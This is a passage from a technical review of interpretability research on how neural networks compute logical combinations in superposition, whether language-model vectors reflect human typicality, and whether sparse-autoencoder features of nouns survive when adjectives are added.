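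Learned directions interfere with one another more than the theory might suggest. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 weight matrices, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, and calculated the least interference a linear readout could achieve on each. The average squared interference was between 0.6% and 20% above the theoretical minimum, while random directions came within 0.05% of it. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model also came close to the minimum in all ten layers compared. The excess therefore seems to come from what the model has learned, and proofs that assume random directions may underestimate interference between real features.

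### Reading an AND from overlapping features

A unit can compute "dog AND violin" by adding the two readouts and comparing the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so 1.5 is the natural threshold. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions the stored vector needs if every pair of features has such a unit and every unit must give the right answer.

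They found that a threshold of 1.5 is usually not the best. Far more pairs have one active member or none than have two, so interference has many more chances to cause a false alarm than a miss. For a million features with ten active, their formulas give a width of about 2,200 dimensions at a threshold of 1.5 and about 1,400 at the best threshold, roughly 1.63. These figures are approximate because the formulas are limits for random directions. Still, a fairly narrow layer can hold enough information to evaluate some 500 billion ANDs correctly. Superposition calls for a stricter AND here, whereas people are more lenient than logic when they combine vague concepts.

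This scheme still uses one unit for every AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) showed that the ANDs can share neurons too. Each neuron sums a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active only if at least two of those features are. To read a particular AND, one averages all the neurons whose subsets include both of its features.

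To see why averaging works, suppose there are 1,000 features, which form 499,500 pairs, and each feature feeds a random 5% of 10,000 neurons. The layer then has about one neuron for every 50 pairwise ANDs, and about 25 neurons receive both members of any given pair. With three features active, the average reading is about 1.05 for a pair if both members are active, 0.10 if only one is, and 0.01 if neither is. A threshold of 0.5 separates these cases by a wide margin, though chance will still cause occasional errors.

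Individual neurons would be nearly impossible to label, because each receives about 50 unrelated features and is active when any two of them are. Writing that rule with AND and OR takes 1,225 pairs. The usual search for formulas cannot express it, or the smaller "two of three" rule. Yet the same layer computes "dog AND violin" in the ordinary logical sense if we look at the average across neurons instead of at each neuron.

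Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Both results hold in the limit of very large networks. As Shi and colleagues point out, the power of the logarithm is the eighth, which comes to about 25 billion for a million features, only 20 times fewer than the number of feature pairs. The bound also has to be divided by the square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.2 would make it larger than the number of pairs.

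### Formulas built on other formulas

Longer formulas need several steps, and small errors in one layer can grow in the next. To control these errors, Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. They outline a proof that such a network can compute deep logical circuits on nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs, with fewer neurons per layer than the circuit has features.

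This works only if the features can be read with a small error. A flat boundary between the inputs that have a feature and those that lack it is not enough. Hänni and colleagues give a case in which two features are separable in this way, but no further layer can make their AND separable. A simple classifier, or probe, may therefore detect two features accurately in a layer that cannot support a logical formula combining them.

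*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to show that computing features requires a far larger network than storing them. Suppose a single architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of N ANDs, with its weights determining which list. Even one set of N different ANDs has N! possible orders, so the weights must be able to specify at least that many functions, which takes about N log N bits. If the network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer has n × n weights with a fixed number of bits per weight, then n must be at least proportional to √(N log N).

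For a million ANDs, Adler and Shavit's lower bound comes to about 4,500 neurons, ignoring constants. By comparison, storing which of a million features are active takes a width proportional to the logarithm of a million, which is about 20. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes the ANDs without error and comes within a factor of √(log N) of their lower bound, if at most two inputs are active. With v active inputs, the network's size grows by a factor of at least v × 2^v, which is over 10,000 when v is ten.

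The lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, not to one particular function, so the construction that computes all pairs can use fewer neurons without contradicting it. Overlapping directions might let a layer store exponentially many features, but the bound limits the number of arbitrary rules the layer can compute to roughly the number of its weights. A logical description that lists all those rules could be very long, but not exponentially longer than the network itself.

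### Recovering rules from the weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) asked whether ordinary training finds similar solutions. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output on a randomly chosen formula that joins eight ANDs with ORs and uses each input once, such as "(x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13) OR …". They did not tell the network which inputs were paired.

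When Adler and colleagues placed the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons that raise the output, the two columns of each pair were almost identical, even though the raw table of weights looks random. For example, the inputs x3 and x11 both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The researchers call such a set of neurons a feature channel. All six neurons receive both inputs and subtract a certain amount, so they respond strongly only when both inputs are on.

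Neuron 4 belongs to the channels of four different ANDs. It responds about as strongly to x3 and x4, which are not a pair, as to the pair x3 and x11. The network as a whole can distinguish the two cases because x3 and x11 share six neurons, while x3 and x4 share only neurons 0 and 4. The network also has neurons that lower the output. In these neurons, paired inputs have weights of opposite signs, so they cancel out when both are present, but one alone can count as evidence against the formula.

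The signs of the weights show how the network computes the formula. To recover the formula automatically, Adler and colleagues ignored the signs and matched each input with the one whose column of absolute weights was most similar. This nearly always found all the pairs once a network had enough training examples to learn its formula well. The method used only the first layer's weights, without activations or a sparse autoencoder. Finding the formula by labeling neurons one at a time would have been much harder, because the rule "x3 AND x11" belongs to a channel rather than to any one of its neurons.

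This is good evidence that a network full of polysemantic neurons can still compute a logical rule, though it comes only from a small network trained to compute such a rule. The inputs were also yes or no, so the experiment could not show whether a high value of x3 would make up for a low value of x11.

The trained networks also needed more neurons than the theory requires. In further tests, each AND joined four inputs, and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began to appear when there were as many ANDs as hidden neurons. The network with eight ANDs had two neurons for every AND, but its neurons were still polysemantic. Adler and colleagues suggest that solutions with overlapping channels are far more common, so training is more likely to find one of them.

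### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task Hänni and colleagues had solved by hand. The standard version had 100 inputs, with exactly three active at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the 4,950 ANDs. The trained networks learned a different solution, in which every neuron contributes to every AND.

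Each neuron in this solution gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, some neurons give both the same weight and others give them different weights. The readout adds the outputs of the first group and subtracts those of the second. If only one input of the pair is active, the two groups cancel. If both are active, the neurons that give both a positive weight respond, and nothing cancels their output. The other inputs add noise, which averaging over many neurons reduces.

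When inputs were less sparse, with ten or more of the 100 active, training tended to find poorer solutions, particularly in networks with no more neurons than inputs. In one of these solutions, the output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the sum of its two inputs, so the network was combining them additively rather than logically. This small result suggests that whether a network combines features logically or additively may depend on how many are active at once.

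Researchers can easily mistake something else for computation in superposition. Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture, which in effect mixed a little of the other inputs into each target, and the network had learned to fit this mixture. The advantage disappeared without the mixing, even when they started from a network that had the advantage and continued training it.

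In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixture and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that computes only half the functions.

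This network gives each input a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codes by moving the activations for one input onto the neurons of another with a code of the same length. Each time, the strongest output became the one for the second input. Training can produce shared codes much like those in the theory, depending on the loss. Language models minimise yet another loss, based on the probability they give to the next word, so neither result applies directly to them. The task also involved graded inputs one at a time, not logical combinations.

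### From neurons to recovered features

An AND can be perfectly readable from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse features readable. Someone who finds "water AND blue" in a model's activations may therefore have found a combination that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this might also explain why researchers can read arbitrary "one or the other but not both" combinations from language models. To show that a model relies on a formula, researchers have to change the features and check that the model's behaviour changes as the formula predicts.

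The recovered features may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues explain that training an autoencoder for sparsity favours one latent for a conjunction over a separate latent for each of its parts. An autoencoder might therefore produce a latent for "blue water" even if the model represents blue and water separately. The apparent concept would then be a product of the method, as "water OR blue" was a product of the axes.

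The proofs assume that features are sparse, but Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are. They also note that some features may take many values instead of two. If some features are not sparse or not binary, the proofs would cover only part of what a network does.

Because of superposition, a network's concepts cannot be read reliably from the labels of single neurons. A formula can describe a neuron correctly without corresponding to anything the network uses, because the relevant feature or rule is spread over many neurons. Superposition doesn't rule out formulas over recovered features, however. A layer of neurons that can't be labelled individually can compute "dog AND violin" exactly, and researchers have read such rules directly from the weights of small trained networks. Whether large models combine their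 features this way remains open, since the constructions prove only that they could.

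## Are a model's representations organised around typical examples?

People can let a good fit to "game" make up for a poor fit to "sport" because each concept has a scale from typical to untypical examples. A model that combined concepts the same way would need such scales too, and researchers can look for them in single concepts. If a language model represents "bird" by something like a prototype, its vector for "robin" should be closer to its vector for "bird" than its vector for "penguin" is. Ranking other birds by their distance from "bird" should also give roughly the same order as people's rankings of how typical they are.

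### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran this test on more than 40 models. Their human data came from studies by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978, in which people rated how well items represented their categories. The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. The models ranged from Word2Vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed vector, to language models with 72 billion parameters. Shani and colleagues excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because the test requires access to a model's internal vectors.

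The researchers first checked whether the vectors fall into the human categories. Each word's vector came either from the model's input layer or from a later layer, after the model had read a sentence such as "This is a robin." An algorithm then sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. The score is 1 if the clusters match the categories perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The models' scores at their best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60.

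The result for the input layer is less certain. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45, but none of the individual scores they list for language models is above 0.29. Bolik and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight models and got only 0.06 to 0.12. Language models seem to sort words into human categories mainly in their later layers.

To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category name, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then correlated the resulting ranking of items with the human typicality ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

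| Model | Rosch 1975 (552 items): input layer | Rosch 1975: layer with the best clusters | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items): input layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg: layer with the best clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

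Most of the large language models scored below 0.2. In all four language models in the table, the layer that best separates the categories preserves less of the typicality order within them than the input layer does. Word2Vec learned only from which words occur near each other, yet it scored higher than Llama 3 70B. Ordinary text therefore contains some information about typicality, so a lack of it in the training data cannot explain the low scores.

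Shani and colleagues interpret the pattern as a difference in strategy, in which models compress meaning aggressively and people keep "inefficient" but richer categories. Their evidence is that the models' clusters scored better than the human categories on a measure that adds the spread of the vectors within each cluster to the number of bits needed to identify an item's cluster. But the clustering algorithm chooses clusters to make that spread small, so its clusters would probably beat any grouping from another source. The typicality result does not depend on this comparison.

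### Comparing sets of latents

Vectors mix many features, so typicality may be present in them but hard to see. Bolik and colleagues repeated the test with sparse autoencoders, which should separate those features. They recorded which latents were active on "robin" in "This is a robin." and on "bird" in "This is a bird." They measured the similarity of the two words as the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of latents.

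Using latents didn't help. Within each category, the correlation between the latents' order and the human order varied around zero, across models from four families and several types of autoencoder. The exception was "crime", which had stronger correlations. It also stood out when the researchers used the models' input vectors instead, but its correlation was strongly negative for many models and strongly positive for Llama 3.1 8B, which is little evidence of human-like structure. Clustering by latents didn't consistently match human categories better than clustering by vectors. The best agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, and rose from 0.40 to 0.44 for Gemma 3 27B with the best autoencoder.

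Words with similar vectors in the same layer of the model did tend to share latents. The autoencoders therefore reproduced much of the model's similarity structure, including its mismatch with human typicality.

### Is the measure at fault?

Shani and colleagues apparently pooled the categories when they calculated their correlations, because the ones they mark as significant are those that would be significant if all the items in a dataset were ranked together. Pooling can hide real agreement between a model and people. Suppose three birds have similarities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 to "bird", and three pieces of furniture have similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to "furniture", both in exactly the human order. When all six are ranked together, the most typical piece of furniture comes below the least typical bird, and the correlation drops from 1 to 0.48. Pooling cannot fully explain the weak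 correlations, though, because Bolik and colleagues analysed each category separately and also found weak correlations for the vectors.

The category's name may also represent its prototype poorly. "Bird" appears in phrases such as "bird flu" and "bird feeder", where the name of a particular bird would not fit, so its vector need not lie in the middle of the vectors for robins, eagles and penguins. Researchers could instead compare each bird's vector with the average of all the birds' vectors. Shani and colleagues describe similarity to the name in their text, but the captions of their results mention the centre of a cluster, so it is not entirely clear which they measured.

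The prompts are another possible cause, since "This is a robin." does little to elicit information about what birds are like. Shani and colleagues compared eight prompts, including one that began "A typical", but they show the comparison only for clustering, not for typicality.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions rather than bare words. They gave a model example descriptions paired with the words they describe, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and took the vector the model formed just before naming the concept. The similarities between these vectors in Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.78 with human ratings for 999 pairs of words. FastText, which like Word2Vec gives each word a fixed vector, reached 0.46. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three pictures.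 The model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, against 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. Both of the model's scores rose as it received more example pairs.

This same model had typicality correlations of 0.16 or less on the two larger datasets, so it evidently contains more human-like structure than its vectors for bare words show. But judging how similar two concepts are is a different task from ranking the members of one category, and a model could do the first well and still rank birds badly. A researcher could settle this by describing each bird, extracting vectors as Xu and colleagues did, and comparing the resulting typicality ranking with Rosch's ratings.

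The autoencoders could add their own distortion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for such a concept lie along a manifold, a curved shape with few dimensions. The days form a loop, for example. When the researchers gradually moved the model's activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, its output probabilities also changed smoothly.

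Autoencoders break these shapes into pieces, with each latent active along a limited stretch that overlaps with others. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which become active every ten years. The overlap between two sets of latents is therefore a poor measure of distance. For example, 1994 can share a last-digit latent with 2004 that it doesn't share with 1995. If typicality were a smooth scale of this kind, two birds far from the prototype might both share no latents with it, even if one was much farther away. This could explain some of what Bolik and colleagues found, but not the weak correlations in the vectors themselves.

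### Similarity to examples instead of a prototype

All these measures assume that a category has one central point. Exemplar theory, a rival of prototype theory in psychology, holds that people compare a new thing with examples they remember. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted experiments from this debate to machine learning.

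In their illustration, one group of learners sees green diamonds called "dax" and purple diamonds called "fep". A second group also sees purple circles called "fep". Both groups then name a green circle, which neither has seen. A learner who follows the rule that green things are daxes will answer "dax" in either group. A learner who relies on overall similarity will answer "dax" in the first group, because a green circle resembles only the green diamonds. In the second group, this learner is undecided, because the green circle shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with some of the feps. The drop in accuracy between the two groups therefore measures reliance on examples.

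On points in a plane, a linear classifier showed almost no drop, a method that predicts directly from similarity to the training points showed a large drop, and neural networks fell in between. Larger networks were closer to the similarity-based method. After further tests on text and images, Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that standard neural networks generalise mainly from examples.

That conclusion is about the answers of networks trained for these tasks, and it may not hold for today's language models. But it shows how a network could have graded categories without storing a prototype. In such a network, a robin's typicality would depend on how similar it is to many other birds, and its distance from the word "bird" might hardly matter.

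### Concepts as regions

In the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, a concept is a region of a space, rather than a single point or a list of examples. The dimensions of the space are qualities such as colour, weight and temperature. The regions are convex, so if two things belong to a concept, everything on the straight line between them does too. For example, if two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw on this theory in *Into the Rabbit Hull* to explain an image model.

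If each thing belongs to the category whose prototype is nearest, then every category occupies a convex region. The points closer to "bird" than to "fish" all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two prototypes. The region for "bird" is the overlap of such half-spaces, one for each other category. Half-spaces are convex, and an overlap of convex regions is always convex.

The same fact makes AND easy in a conceptual space, because the overlap of two concepts is also convex. OR and NOT usually produce regions that are not convex. The shades that are red or green don't include all the shades in between, and the things that are not birds surround the birds. A space built around prototypes can therefore still combine two concepts by a strict logical AND.

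### The Minkowski hypothesis

Fel and colleagues studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. It divides a picture into small patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each one. They began with the usual assumption that features are directions and trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents, of which about eight are active per token. The autoencoder accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations, but several patterns seemed to fit the assumption badly, so they proposed an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis.

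The idea comes from how attention works. An attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result lies within the smallest convex region containing those vectors. The model then adds the heads' results together. Suppose one head can produce any point between (0, 0) and (4, 0), and another any point between (0, 0) and (0, 2). Their sums fill a rectangle four units wide and two units high. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum.

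On this hypothesis, a token for a brown rabbit is a sum of mixtures:

x = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …) + (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …) + …

Each bracket is a mixture whose weights add up to 1. The vectors a₁, a₂, … are archetypes, or landmarks, of one kind, such as animals, and b₁, b₂, … are archetypes of another, such as colours. The token is close to the rabbit archetype among animals and the brown archetype among colours. Only a few kinds contribute to any one token.

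This is still a weighted sum of vectors, as in the linear representation hypothesis, but here the weights are limited. A mixture can't contain more than 100% of the rabbit archetype, whereas a token can always move further along a "rabbit" direction. Evidence for the new hypothesis therefore has to show that such limits exist.

The argument from attention doesn't by itself show that a model's representations are organised around typical examples. It holds for any attention layer, even an untrained one. The hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same from one picture to another, but the values in an attention layer change with every picture.

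Fel and colleagues offer three observations, which they call preliminary:

- **Paths between tokens.** The straight line between two tokens soon moves away from all real tokens, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to them. This is weak support, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and contains every such line. The result fits only if the two tokens draw on different kinds of archetype, or if real tokens fill little of the region. Sparse directions would produce the same effect, since a point halfway between two tokens mixes the features of both.
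- **Few archetypes.** Mixtures of about ten archetypes reconstructed the tokens of a picture better than the autoencoder did. But the method could choose new archetypes for each picture, whereas the autoencoder used the same 32,000 directions for all of them.
- **Groups of archetypes.** After sorting, the archetypes fell into groups that tend to be active together. Ordinary features that often occur together could also form groups.

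The patterns that first raised doubts about directions are ambiguous too. The learned directions were more similar to one another than random ones, and the concepts most useful for one task, such as finding the outlines of objects, lay close together. This clustering contradicts the idea that directions are spread as far apart as possible, but not the idea that features are directions. Some pairs of directions were opposite and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts, and a single axis describes such a pair well. Three latents were active on nearly all tokens and encoded position, so not every feature is sparse. The pattern that best fits mixtures is that tokens changed smoothly between neighbouring patches of an object, even after the researchers removed information about position.

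Even if the hypothesis is true, activations alone can't reveal the archetypes. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. Someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to identify the archetypes.

### Concepts that are active elsewhere

The features in DINOv2 that look most like logical concepts came from the same autoencoder. For many classes of object, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three latents that matter most for classification is active everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop activating when the researchers remove the object, so they are not background detectors. A natural label for the rabbit latent is "rabbit in the picture AND NOT rabbit in this patch".

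The "Elsewhere" latent has to combine two facts, that the picture contains a rabbit and that the patch does not. Resemblance alone cannot explain this, because a latent that measured dissimilarity to rabbits, the way people can judge "not a cat", would be most active in pictures with no rabbit, where the "Elsewhere" latent is inactive.

These latents are therefore good evidence for something like AND NOT, but not for a separate logical mechanism, because a weighted sum with a threshold could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing that from a strict rule would require borderline cases, such as a patch that shows only the tip of an ear. Fel and colleagues use the phrase "fuzzy spatial logic". They also warn that a map of where such a latent is active could make the model seem to recognise rabbits by the grass around them.

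### Concepts with an internal geometry

A single direction can record only how strongly a concept is present. Typicality would need more than one direction, because two image patches can both clearly show a cauliflower and still differ in how typical the cauliflower is. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders that give each concept a block of several directions. The length of the block's contribution measures how strongly the concept is present, and its position within the block shows which variety of the concept is present.

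In DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, the blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when allowed up to sixteen. Blocks of two to four directions also described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did. One block covers cabbages and cauliflowers, and images generated for points along a path through it change smoothly from leaves to florets. In InceptionV1, an older image network, a single block represents curves of every orientation, where earlier researchers had found a family of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations.

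Fel and colleagues also created artificial data by adding points from several known shapes, then tested how well different methods could recover each shape's contribution. Their block methods recovered 93% to 97% of the variation, and an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. A method that treats each data point as belonging to one of several components recovered only 38%. Its weights represent uncertainty about which component is responsible, such as "rabbit" or "fox", so they can't represent two components present together, such as "rabbit" and "brown". When the researchers added the components instead of averaging them, the figure rose to 88%. Because the data were built as sums, the test can't show that real networks add their concepts.

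### Prototypes that people would not choose

An example's position within a concept does not by itself show how typical it is. The archetypes of the Minkowski hypothesis are corners of a region, whereas a human prototype is usually nearer the middle. If birds varied only in size, the corners would be the hummingbird and the ostrich, and a robin would be a mixture of the two. A model could organise birds this way, with clear landmarks and a convex region, but represent the most typical bird only as a blend of unusual ones.

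The prototype can also be in the middle and still produce the wrong order. Suppose a model places its bird prototype at 0 on a line and its fish prototype at 20, with eagles at 1, penguins at 2 and robins at 3. Every bird is closest to the bird prototype, so the model categorises them all correctly. But people rank robins as the most typical, then eagles, then penguins, and the model's order has a correlation of −0.5 with theirs. This kind of geometry would produce both the good categories and the poor typicality that Shani and colleagues found.

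A model whose prototype for "bird" was closer to a penguin than to a robin could combine concepts the way people do and still disagree with them about the results. If it averaged its prototypes for "pet" and "bird", a strong match to "pet" could make up for a weak match to "bird", as it does for people. But if a penguin and a robin matched "pet" equally well, the model would accept the penguin as a pet bird more readily.

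## When words are combined in a phrase, do the features of each word survive?

If features combine by Boolean AND or by plain addition, the phrase "yellow shovel" should keep all the latents of "shovel" and add those of "yellow". People tend to drop clashing attributes when they combine concepts, but being yellow doesn't clash with being a shovel, so this tendency gives no reason to expect a loss either.

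A wide enough autoencoder can keep the latents of both parts when two features are combined, provided that the activations are sums of independent features. Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations of this kind by adding known feature directions, and trained autoencoders to reconstruct them. They then compared the latents active for a pair of features with all the latents active for either feature alone. With up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, the two sets usually had an intersection over union (IoU) between 0.8 and 1. Narrow autoencoders did worst, mostly because some expected latents failed to activate for the pair.

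### The adjective experiment

Real phrases gave a different result. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 sequences that start with a bare noun and add up to five adjectives, mostly for colour, size and condition. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a ___." and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Their measure is

share lost = (latents active on the bare noun but not after k adjectives) / (latents active on the bare noun)

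If 40 latents are active on "shovel" alone and 28 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the share lost is 12/40, or 30%, regardless of how many new latents become active in the phrase.

Across eight models, adding adjectives to a noun typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. A single adjective removed about half of them in deep layers and fewer in early layers. Going from one adjective to five raised the loss by roughly 20 percentage points, with most of the rise at the start. Bolik and colleagues also compared each phrase with the one before it and found that adding the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

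They then ran the same autoencoder on the activations of earlier layers to check whether the lost latents had been active there. They also looked at the value that the encoder computes for a latent before the step that determines whether the latent is active. A value near zero means that the activation contains little in that latent's direction, and a strongly negative value suggests that something is suppressing the latent.

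| Model | Type of autoencoder | Lost latents that were active in earlier layers | Value of those latents on the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (five sizes) | Learned cutoff, Matryoshka training | 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | Mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 Small | TopK | 50–80% at the peak, in middle layers | No clear pattern |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TopK-style | About 40% in all layers | More often near zero than negative |
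| Mistral 7B | ReLU | About 80% in the few layers available | Almost all negative |

In the smallest Gemma model, around 80% of these latents were near zero on the noun. Bolik and colleagues conclude that latents usually disappear on the noun without being suppressed, and that Mistral is the main exception.

The last column may reflect the autoencoders as much as the models, though. A ReLU autoencoder switches a latent off only when its value is zero or below, so Mistral's lost latents could count as near zero only if they fell between −0.1 and 0. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, so it can switch off a latent with a clearly positive value if enough others are stronger. That would explain why many of GPT-2's lost latents were neither near zero nor negative.

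Gemma's autoencoders have a learned cutoff above zero, and any value between the cutoff and its negative counts as near zero. If the cutoff is 2, a latent that drops from 2.1 to 1.9 counts as lost even though it has barely changed. Weighting each latent by its activation would show how many of the losses are this small.

A fixed number of active latents also makes the simple expectation impossible to meet, as Bolik and colleagues point out. If 32 latents are always active and "yellow" activates 8 new ones, 8 old ones must become inactive, a loss of 25% whatever the model does. The Gemma results are better evidence because those autoencoders have no such limit.

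### Does the model lose the feature, or only the autoencoder?

If the directions that "yellow" adds point partly against a latent's direction, this interference could switch the latent off. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of up to 2,000 latent directions to the activation for the bare noun. In the Gemma models, combinations with positive weights caused realistic losses in some early and middle layers, but these losses did not grow with depth as real ones do. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, even negative weights caused heavy losses, although real adjectives affect all the models about equally. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause.

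The test is rough. Each random addition had the same length as the noun's activation, but a real adjective may change the activation much less. The directions for "yellow" might also overlap with those for physical objects far more than random directions do.

Feature absorption, another candidate, occurs when a latent for a general property stays off because a more specific latent has taken over its contribution. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "starts with S" and the word "short". Both properties are present whenever "short" appears. An autoencoder could activate a latent for each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could also give the "short" latent a direction that combines both properties and activate only that latent, at a strength of about 1.41 if the two properties' directions are at right angles. Both options rebuild the activation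 perfectly, but training penalises total strength and therefore favours the single latent.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent was about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the first latent, but about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they took out its "starts with S" component first, removing the rest made little difference. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

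They describe such an encoder as computing "starts with S" AND NOT "short". The formula correctly describes when the latent is active, but the model still treats "short" as a word that starts with S. An AND NOT in a latent's label can therefore come from the autoencoder's training.

The same thing could happen with "yellow shovel." Every plastic beach shovel is a shovel, so if the phrase activates a latent for beach shovels, that latent could also carry the general "shovel" direction. The general latent would then not activate, even though the model still represented a shovel.

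Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the losses look similar with Matryoshka autoencoders. These are trained at several nested sizes at once, which encourages general latents and reduces absorption. But all their Gemma autoencoders are Matryoshka and none of their others are, so the two groups differ in model as well as training method. Comparing both kinds of autoencoder on one model would be more convincing.

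The absorption test in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, could be adapted into a more direct check. The test measures how much of the "starts with S" direction the model's activation contains and how much of it the main "starts with S" latents supply. If the latents supply less than the activation contains, that is one sign of absorption. A researcher could train a classifier to find a direction for "shovel" and make the same comparison on "yellow shovel". If the direction is still present but the "shovel" latents are inactive, the model still represents "shovel" and only the autoencoder has failed to capture it.

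The losses could also come from composite latents, which represent two properties together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that sparsity favours these latents when the two properties often occur together. If they cause the losses, common phrases like "red apple" should lose more of the noun's latents than rare ones like "yellow shovel".

Finally, an autoencoder analyzes only one point in the network. The model may have used some "shovel" latents in earlier layers and no longer require them on the noun in the layer examined. This fits the lost latents that were active in earlier layers, but even at the peak in the Gemma models, 20% to 50% of the lost latents were not active there. The check is also imperfect, because an autoencoder trained on one layer may be inaccurate on another.

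### The missing control

Part of the loss may occur because some latents on the noun respond to its position or grammar rather than its meaning. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes straight after "a". In "This is a yellow shovel", it comes one word later and follows an adjective. The first adjective causes a large loss and later ones cause smaller losses, which fits this explanation because only the first turns a bare noun into a modified one.

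Bolik and colleagues do not report a comparison with words that barely change the meaning, such as "particular" in "This is a particular shovel." If, for example, "particular" removed 40% of the latents and "yellow" removed 45%, very little of the loss would be due to the colour itself.

To help identify what the lost latents represent, GPT-4o-mini described each latent and then used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The predictions tended to be slightly less accurate for lost latents than for those that stayed active, but the ranges overlapped. The lost latents may be harder to describe, and prediction accuracy doesn't measure whether they had anything to do with shovels.

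### White birds and small birds

Earlier research had the same difficulty separating the effects of the model from those of the method. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied vectors from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to get one vector for white birds and another for small birds. Each vector matched the right pictures, but their sum did not pick out small white birds.

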